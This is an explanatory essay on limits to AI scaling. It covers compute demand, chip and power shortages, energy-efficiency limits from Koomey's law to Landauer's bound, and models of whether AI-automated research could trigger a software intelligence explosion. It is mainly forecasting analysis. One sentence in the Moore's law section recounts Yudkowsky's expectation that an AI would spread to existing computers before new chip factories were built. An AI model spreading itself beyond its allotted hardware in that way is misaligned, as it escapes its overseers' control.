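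The number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. If demand and supply kept growing at their current rates, demand would almost triple relative to supply each year. But it's hard to tell when demand would overtake supply, because Epoch AI's estimate of current demand ranges from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Many of the tokens in these totals come from small, cheap models, such as those that summarize search results, so counting tokens may exaggerate the growth in demand for chips.

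Rental prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although chips usually get cheaper with age. Epoch AI expects people who need the best models to pay more for them, while everyone else moves to smaller models, which keep improving.

A lasting shortage would also make training more expensive, because a chip used for training can't also serve customers. The study of 2030 assumed that a developer would use about 80% of its chips to train new models. That share will be harder to justify if customers would pay for more capacity than the company can offer.

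### Larger projects take longer

Investors are more likely to pay for more computing power in steps, seeing what each generation of models earns before deciding about the next, than to pay for a thousandfold increase at once. According to Epoch AI, one economic model suggests that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. But real investors don't know what a much larger AI model would earn, and they would lose an enormous amount if it earned too little. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

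Each step takes longer than the last, because larger projects need things that nobody has built yet.

| Investment in computing power | What the developer has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
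| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and its value had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate someone would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer projects to delay that until about 2035.

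The size of that delay is uncertain. A trillion dollars is less than a hundred times what OpenAI had, so one extra year for each tenfold step would account for only about two years. Epoch AI estimates five years by assuming that delays accumulate as investors wait for the results of one stage before committing to the next, but it says the delays could plausibly grow only half as fast. Companies can also shorten them. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data center in 122 days, while projects of that size usually take one or two years.

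So far, the largest developers have sped up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending has quadrupled each year since 2023. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But these projects are still in the middle rows of the table. The longest delays come when AI companies need new chip factories, which they would have to order years before they knew what the current models could earn.

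### What a slowdown would do to capabilities

A model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converts slower growth in computing power into delays in capabilities. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends on its effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments that use an amount of compute E:

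dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Bloom and colleagues used nearly the same equation for chip density, with researchers in place of experiments. If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Slower growth in computing power therefore slows progress in two ways, because developers train smaller models than they otherwise would and discover better methods more slowly.

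METR's time horizons and OpenAI's computing power both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Given these trends, the equations imply that the two growth rates are proportional. If growth in computing power slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models that each come in several sizes trained with the same methods. On a log-log plot, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, and the slope was similar in both families. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. Because they tested only two families, the researchers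 don't consider the evidence decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows around 2028. By 2029, on the old trend, AI would have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. With the slowdown, it would reach that point in 2033. An 80% chance of completing such tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed.

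Recent progress makes the four-year delay look less likely. If METR's uncertain estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about right, models in February 2026 were less than four doublings from a working month, or roughly 170 hours. At 89 days per doubling, they would reach it in early 2027. At METR's slowest estimate, 196 days per doubling, they would reach it by the spring of 2028, about when the slowdown was due to begin. The slowdown could still delay the 80% milestone and anything beyond it.

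The forecast also assumes that computing power for experiments, not the number or skill of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If AI systems could do much of the research and make better use of the same chips, progress might continue after hardware growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility by assumption, so their results aren't evidence against it.

### Whether revenue can keep paying

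The best reason to doubt a slowdown is that AI companies' income has grown faster than their spending. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that investors might be convinced to fund further scaling if a new model earned over $20 billion in its first year. It also noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. A company that expected to do a twentieth of that work with AI could justify spending trillions on chips.

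Revenue on this scale makes funding much less likely to run out in the next year or two. It also reduces the problem of waiting for results, since companies can see customers paying for current models while they plan the next data center. A developer with rising income can also take chips from less profitable users, and Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI.

But revenue can't grow at these rates for long either. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold. Two more years at that rate would take it from $45 billion to $4.5 trillion, about 4% of world output, and a third year would take it to about 40%. Well before then, the company would have to take most of its revenue from other businesses or sell to an economy that AI had made much larger. If AI does make the economy grow that fast, the growth could pay for more chips, but the factories to make them would still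 take years to build.

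## How energy limits scaling

Energy limits computation in two ways. First, utilities and developers can deliver only so much power to data centers in a given year. They can raise that limit by paying for new power plants and transmission lines, but these can take as long to build as chip factories. Second, a chip can perform only so many operations per joule, a limit that depends on circuit design and ultimately on physics.

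A watt is one joule per second. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Running a 1 GW data center for a year takes 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity.

### Why power demand grows more slowly than computation

The power a training run needs depends on its total computation, how long it lasts and how many operations the hardware performs per joule:

power = training compute ÷ (run length × operations per joule)

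The growth rates combine in the same way. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI give an example in which training compute grows fourfold a year, runs last 26% longer each year, and hardware performs 40% more operations per joule. Power then grows each year by a factor of

4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) ≈ 2.27

Other plausible rates give a similar result. If efficiency improves by 28% and training runs lengthen by 40% each year, power demand grows about 2.2-fold a year. The power demand of the largest runs grew at that rate between 2018 and 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 megawatts (million watts), and two years later xAI trained Grok 3 in a data center with a capacity of about 150 megawatts.

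Lengthening training runs will soon stop holding down power demand, because developers gain little from runs that last most of a year. If runs stopped getting longer, growing compute fourfold a year would require power to grow about 2.9-fold a year. EPRI points out that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute. Better chips might not reduce power demand either, since a developer short of electricity would probably use them to train a larger model.

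### Forecasts for 2030

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power demand of the largest training runs by drawing growth rates at random from a range for each of three factors. They assumed that each year training compute would grow 3.6- to 4.9-fold, energy efficiency would improve by 33% to 52%, and runs would lengthen by 10% to 20%. The higher efficiency figure assumes that developers switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would double the operations per joule over five years. The forecast starts at about 100 MW in early 2025 and has the largest run needing 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

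A rough calculation supports the lower end of that range. Epoch AI's earlier study projected a 2030 training run on almost 20 million H100-equivalents. An H100 needs about 1,500 watts, including servers and cooling, so 20 million would draw 30 GW. But a developer in 2030 would use newer chips. If efficiency improves by 33% a year for seven years after the H100's release in 2022, the same computation would take about 4 GW, or 6 GW if it improves by 26% a year.

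*Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives a similar figure, based on machines instead of training runs. Among the systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened, power demand doubled every year between 2019 and 2025, while computation per watt improved by 34% a year. If these trends hold until June 2030, the leading machine will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, more power than any industrial facility uses today. According to the paper, power will probably limit growth more than chip production or money.

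These are forecasts of how much power developers will want. Epoch AI notes that nobody has shown that suppliers could deliver 4 to 16 GW by 2030, especially at the upper end.

In its central projection, which accounts for shortages, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the world's data centers to use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026), so data centers' share would rise from 1.7% to about 3%. Data centers that focus on AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and the IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030.

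Tripling in five years is growth of about 25% a year. EPRI, which mostly extends trends in chip sales and investment, expects AI power capacity to grow by 60% to 70% a year and pass 100 GW worldwide by 2030. A rough comparison of the two projections starts with AI's share of the electricity data centers used in 2024, which was about 15% of 415 TWh. Adding 50% for 2025 and then tripling the result gives about 280 TWh in 2030. That would take about 46 GW of capacity running at 70% of its maximum, which is less than half of EPRI's figure.

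If AI's electricity use grows by 25% a year, as the IEA projects, and hardware efficiency by 34% to 40%, the computation that AI data centers perform will grow only about 1.7-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each year has recently been growing 2.5-fold annually, so either the IEA's projection is too low or growth in chip sales will slow well before 2030.

Better software doesn't necessarily reduce AI's total energy use. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making videos, reasoning at length and running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple reply, and people are increasingly using AI for these tasks.

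### The largest sites so far

The largest AI data center passed 1 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, could supply its computing hardware with 1,037 MW. It puts xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Cooling adds roughly a fifth at New Carlisle, for a total of about 1.24 GW. The record in March 2025 was 300 MW, so it has grown about 2.3-fold a year, slightly faster than the trend behind the 9 GW forecast.

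The projects now under construction would not keep up that pace. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2.263 GW of power for computing in the second quarter of 2028, about 1.7-fold growth a year from New Carlisle's current size. However, Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction. It found from satellite images and permits that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, so a larger one could still open in 2028. A 9 GW machine would need more than three times as much power as Fairwater, including cooling.

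Developers could also spread one training run over several sites to draw on several local grids at once. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area. The sites must exchange updates throughout training, which requires a lot of optical fibre and wastes some computing time, but EPRI thinks it could work in principle even over thousands of miles. Spreading out a run would not increase the total supply of electricity, and other users would still compete for it.

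### Getting power to the site

The United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble getting it to them, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). EPRI also considers timing the grid's main difficulty. A data center takes two to three years to build, as IEA's *Energy demand from AI* notes, and expanding the energy system takes longer. A new American power plant typically starts operating about five years after its developer requests a grid connection. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* therefore proposes judging sites by "speed-to-power", or how soon they can get electricity for their chips.

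Some states could also run short of electricity even if the country as a whole has enough generating capacity. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford and Wilson) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. In Virginia, the only state where they already use more than 20%, their share would rise to between 39% and 57%, and the state would have to rebuild much of its grid.

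To avoid the wait, many American developers plan to burn natural gas on site. xAI used gas generators at the first Colossus while it waited for more power from the grid. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns, and its demand can change by more than half of its capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must install 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators to run a 1 GW data center off the grid. Many sites will also need batteries to smooth the swings in demand.

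Gas turbines are in short supply too. Orders rose 70% in 2025. Developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects that the IEA tracked by satellite. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, which would be enough for a few machines of the size forecast for that year, but probably not for the whole industry. Some developers are turning to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. In *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, DIGITIMES expects manufacturers to begin mass-producing them.

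### Whether power or chips run short first

SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* disputes the claim in that article's title, arguing that the largest technology companies would install even more computing capacity if they could get the chips. It says that power and packaging were the main constraints earlier in the boom, but that the industry now can't make enough advanced logic and memory.

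*Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, by upcurious, summarizes an argument by Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. Patel thinks power is easier to expand than chip production because its supply chains are simpler and developers can choose among gas turbines, solar, nuclear and the grid, whereas an advanced chip factory has no substitute.

The low cost of electricity relative to chips supports Patel's argument. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses only about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost of the chip and its power by 9%. If the chip sat idle for one of those five years, its owner would lose about $6,000 worth of use, twice the cost of its lifetime electricity. Developers can therefore afford to pay well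 above the usual price for power that arrives sooner.

More money can't immediately produce more turbines and transformers. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists both as bottlenecks, alongside grid connections, memory and advanced packaging. The agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until it ends, chips probably limit the industry as a whole, while power determines which sites can open on time. If memory supply catches up with demand before grid capacity does, power is likely to become the main limit.

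A shortage of power could also make the shortage of chips worse. Nvidia's B200 performs about 62% more operations per joule than the H100, so a site with a fixed power supply can do more computation if its owner replaces chips that still work. At recent rates of progress, replacing all the chips every two years would let computation grow by about a third a year on average without a new grid connection, though that is far below the present growth rate.

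### Koomey's law and its slowdown

The number of operations that computers perform per joule has risen exponentially since the 1940s, a trend known as Koomey's law. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that it doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since, which means efficiency now improves about 13-fold per decade, down from about a hundredfold.

An average over the whole period can hide this slowdown. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) uses a single doubling time of 1.57 years for 1946 to 2009 and predicts from it that processors will reach a fundamental physical limit within 15 to 60 years. Progress has since been slower than that rate.

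One cause of the slowdown was the end of Dennard scaling, after which shrinking transistors saved much less energy. AI chips have done somewhat better than processors in general. The energy efficiency of the most widely used ones has improved by 40% a year, doubling about every two years, although a broader set of 47 chips improved by only 26% a year. Part of the recent progress comes from using numbers with fewer bits, and developers can't keep halving the number of bits.

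Koomey's law is another long-run trend in computing that shows no sign of runaway improvement. Engineers had far better computers after 2000 than before, but energy efficiency improved at about half the earlier rate.

### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A device that erases one bit must give off at least

E = kT ln 2

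as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies to anything that erases bits, whatever its material.

Ordinary logic constantly erases bits. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so they can't be recovered from the output. Ho and colleagues describe a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers that has 16 AND gates and 12 adders, roughly 300 transistors in all. About a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch at any one time, so one multiplication switches at least 30.

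An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so this ratio doesn't show how much more efficient chips could become. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and performs about 540,000 operations in each clock cycle, or about 148,000 transistors per operation. If a tenth of them switch and each switch erases one bit, an operation erases about 15,000 bits, and each switch uses about 16,000 times the minimum energy.

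Some of that excess is unavoidable because heat can flip a stored bit. If an energy barrier E protects the bit, the chance of a flip at each opportunity is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the chance is one half, so the device couldn't store anything. With a barrier of 40kT, the chance is about 4 in 10¹⁸. Reliable transistors therefore need ten to a few hundred times Landauer's minimum.

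Wires account for much of the rest. To send a signal, a chip must charge a wire, which takes an energy of CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. Charging a wire 100 nanometres long, about the distance between neighbouring transistors on an H100, takes about 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 0.7 volts, more than 3,000 times Landauer's minimum. Sending a signal farther takes far more energy. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, roughly 30 times as much as the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation.

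### How far conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues used these costs to estimate the best possible efficiency of conventional chips. They considered CMOS, the technology in nearly all current processors, and added up the energy used by transistors and by wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of transistors that switch, c is the wires' capacitance per metre, L is the length of each wire, and V is the voltage. The formula assumes that each switching transistor charges one wire. They estimated a range for how low each quantity could go, then drew many combinations at random from those ranges.

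| Quantity | Range at the limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Less energy would cause too many errors |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | The multiplier itself, with or without extra control circuits |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About 240 today, but transistors can still shrink |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | Today's value at best reduced tenfold |
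| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 today, but transistors leak more at low voltage |

The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times as much energy, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for roughly a 200-fold improvement. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

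At 26% to 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would arrive between 2038 and 2045, 16 to 23 years after the H100's release. Progress may slow before then because engineers would have to reduce voltage, wire length and capacitance together, and capacitance per metre has hardly changed in fifteen years. The calculation is optimistic for language models because it leaves out most of the energy used to move data to and from separate memory chips. But it also excludes some technologies that might do better, such as optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory.

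### Reversible circuits and the brain

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its output to recover the input. One such gate takes bits a and b and outputs a, plus a 0 if the bits match or a 1 if they differ. Anyone who knows the output can work out b, so the gate erases nothing and has no minimum energy use. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* argues that reversible computation is the only way around the limit.

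To save energy in practice, the circuits must also recover the energy used to charge their wires. Conventional chips charge and discharge wires abruptly and lose this energy as heat. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage slowly and returns most of the energy to the power supply. For a wire with capacitance C and a voltage change V, the loss falls from about CV² to about CV² × τ/t when the change takes a time t much longer than the wire's natural charging time τ. Taking ten times as long therefore cuts the loss to about a tenth.

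But a circuit that runs ten times as slowly does a tenth as much work, so a developer would need about ten times as many circuits. While an H100 costs ten times as much as its electricity, the extra chips would cost more than the energy they save. Slower circuits would make more sense if chips became very cheap or power very scarce. Reversible programs also have to store intermediate results or spend time undoing them, and Ho and colleagues expect that engineers would have to redesign their circuits substantially.

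The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which people often cite as proof that much more efficient computation is possible. The strength of this evidence depends on how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work, which nobody knows. If it needs 10¹⁵, the brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 35 times as many as an H100 and well within the estimated limit for conventional chips. If it needs 10¹⁷, the brain is about 3,500 times as efficient as an H100 and beyond that limit for 16-bit arithmetic. If it needs only 10¹³, the H100 is already more efficient than the brain.

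The brain's advantage in learning looks much larger. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. Training Grok 4 on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 520 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 150,000 times as much. However, the comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain, and Grok 4 learned from far more text than anyone could read. The brain also learns by different methods, and most of the gap may come from those methods rather than from its hardware. The brain shows that a system can learn a great deal on very little power, but engineers may not be able to build chips that do the same.

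### How soon each limit matters

Until about 2030, how fast suppliers can deliver power matters much more than the physical limits of chips. Even at the faster rate of 40% a year, efficiency will improve only about fivefold in five years, which is less than half of the doublings in a 200-fold improvement. If the power demand of the largest training runs kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would rise about 50-fold over the same period.

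Electricity supply could end the present growth in training compute in the 2030s, even without manufacturing or construction bottlenecks. If H100s had used all the electricity the world consumed in 2025, running at 40% of their peak speed, they could have performed about 3 × 10³¹ operations, or about 50,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a single run would reach that size around 2032. Chips 200 times as efficient would delay this by only three years. Growth in training compute must therefore slow by the mid-2030s, unless the world produces far more electricity or abandons conventional chips.

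The efficiency limit would eventually limit how far the price of computation can fall. Electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost of using an H100. If chips became 200 times as efficient and the hardware cost nothing, computation would still cost about 1/2,000 of what it does now at today's electricity prices. If price-performance kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, computation would reach that price in about 19 years. After that, the steady fall in price that began in the 1940s could continue only if electricity became cheaper or engineers found a different way to build computers.

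## Whether software progress can outrun the hardware limits

Shortages of chips and electricity limit how many operations a developer can buy, but better software gets more out of each operation. If AI systems did the software research, software might keep improving quickly after hardware growth had slowed, because better AI software would speed up the search for still better software on the same chips. Whether this software feedback loop sped up or faded would depend on how fast improvements get harder to find and on how much research AI can do without more chips for experiments.

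### Moore's law and the speed of engineers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that extended Moore's law at its historical rate. It showed a thousand-dollar computer matching the human brain, then reaching a thousand times and later a billion times the brain's power. Yudkowsky asked why the rate should stay the same once such machines existed. Kurzweil answered, off the cuff, that the machines would allow the trend to continue. He seemed to suggest that chips would get harder to improve just as fast as the machines got better at improving them.

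Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that coincidence. As in his thought experiment about Intel, he expected chips to improve faster if much faster minds replaced human engineers, whose brains had stayed the same speed while chips improved. A mind running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubted such minds would still need 18 months for each new generation of chips.

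Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. They had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When it relaxed that restraint to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect more inflation, and the trade-off shifted. The price series for computing likewise comes from a period when people did the engineering, and the trend might not hold if AI did that work instead.

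Hanson trusted the historical record more. In experiments, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine the details. Hanson thought that AI forecasters also relied too much on imagined details, and he wanted them to show that new concepts worked on familiar cases first. Nobody can directly observe the "difficulty" in Yudkowsky's argument the way they can count the transistors on a chip.

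Yudkowsky also went beyond the evidence when he argued that human engineers could never have achieved exponential growth if the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. That would be true of a fixed number of engineers. But the chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so density could keep doubling even as each doubling got harder. We have to separate the rise in difficulty from the rise in effort to predict what AI researchers would achieve.

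By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He thought better algorithms would bring larger gains, and that an AI would spread to existing computers before anyone could build a new chip factory.

### When software growth would speed up

A simple equation separates difficulty from effort:

growth rate of A = c × L^a × A^(−b)

Here A is software efficiency, L is research input, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much additional research helps, and b measures how quickly research gets harder as software improves. Bloom and colleagues used the same equation for chips, with a = 1.

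If b is positive and L stays the same, A's growth rate falls as A rises. Developers can keep A growing at a steady rate only by increasing L, which means adding researchers and equipment. Each doubling of L then supports a/b doublings of A, and this ratio is the returns to research, r.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), so each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table sets b to 1 and assumes the first doubling takes three months.

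| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.23 times | the same | 0.87 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 19 months | 3 months | under 4 weeks |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.6 years | 2.5 years | 17 months |

Even with r at 0.7, the loop brings fast progress at first. But by one common estimate, software efficiency has recently been tripling every year, and at that rate it would rise 1,000-fold in a little over six years without the loop. Progress from the loop would therefore start well ahead of the recent trend but end up behind it.

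For chips, Bloom's estimates imply that r is about 5, since b is only 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, they imply that r is about 0.3. Chip research could therefore accelerate more than software research if machines did all the work, but people would have to build new factories and chips to benefit from each improvement, whereas a company can install better software on the chips it already has.

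The equation treats a better AI as equivalent to more AI researchers of the same kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency from the ability to do new kinds of tasks. In its model, a 1% improvement in technology raises the research that AI does per unit of computation by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. Research needs every kind of task, so extra copies of an AI help less and less while some tasks still require humans. If 10% of tasks require humans and μ is 0.5, technology must improve a hundredfold to reduce that share to 1%. A large η can't make up for a μ of zero indefinitely, because the remaining human work would limit the pace of research.

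### Estimates of the returns to research

Davidson's 2023 report modelled several feedback loops together. In the model, AI automates a growing share of the work, which speeds up research on both chips and software, while developers also spend more on computation. The estimate of about three years from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks combines these effects, so it doesn't show what software progress could do alone.

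Eth and Davidson studied the software loop by itself in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that r might be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI could do all AI research. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated r at between 0.4 and 3.6, centered on 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the chance of acceleration about 60%.

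Their model also depends on two uncertain quantities. One is the initial gain from automating research, which they thought would make progress 2 to 32 times as fast. The other is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they put at 6 to 16 factors of ten. At a threefold improvement each year, that would be roughly 13 to 34 years of progress.

Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations from these ranges at random. They found a 60% chance that AI would make at least three years of progress within one year, and a 40% chance that it would do so within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances were about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. Ten years of progress in four months would come very close to AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. These probabilities depend on the ranges, which Davidson and Houlden chose with little data.

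*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate r from growth rates. If software has been improving steadily, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Research input includes researchers, computation for experiments, and AI that helps with research, with the growth of each weighted by its share of spending. Using estimates that both software efficiency and research input have been tripling each year, the paper gets an r of 1, which is on the boundary.

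Other estimates of algorithmic progress would put r well above or below 1. The table applies the same method to several of these estimates, assuming that research input doubles or triples each year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r if input triples | r if input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8× | 0.9 | 1.5 |
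| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The historical record therefore can't settle whether software research would accelerate without human researchers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill find a substantial probability that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But they consider this evidence suggestive at best, because they think the data are weak and the models misspecified.

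### Whether more researchers can replace more experiments

AI that did the thinking of a million researchers might still have to wait for experimental results. A developer usually has to train models to find out whether a new idea works, and training uses chips. If research needs more experiments as well as more thought, a software feedback loop could fade even with r above 1.

Yudkowsky offers a rough way to tell whether a field is shorter of researchers' time or of equipment. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are short of researchers' time. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so thinking twice as fast might not speed up their research much. AI developers have good reason to keep their expensive chips running all night, so their field seems more like astronomy.

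Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for total research effort F. With equal weights on computation K and researchers L, it is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a developer has one unit of each and AI then multiplies the number of researchers by 100. If σ is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and effort rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, effort only about doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers could not raise it beyond double.

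The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by the researchers' share of research input must exceed 1, so r would have to exceed 3 if researchers accounted for a third of the input. If σ is below 1, software progress can explode only if improvements get easier to find as software improves. If they did get easier to find, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

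To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies responded as researchers became more expensive relative to computation. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. The first estimate of σ was 2.58, so a 1% rise in relative wages went with about 2.6% more computation per employee. This suggests that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

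For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of operations. A developer about to train a very large model may need to test its ideas on nearly as large a scale, so experiments use more compute as models grow. They therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of experiments it could run at the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

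The estimates conflict because computation got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation as its price fell, which suggests they were replacing researchers with chips. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. If research progress depends on these experiments, companies were spending more on them even as their price rose, apparently because they couldn't do without them.

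If the first model were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the result. It changed the result completely, which counts against the first estimate. However, the second estimate relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computation each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although the second model is supposed to measure the effect of changes in that number.

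Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but could affect it greatly if the ratio changed as the company grew. Whitfill and Wu also counted people who did no research in their staff figures, and had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and salary websites. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

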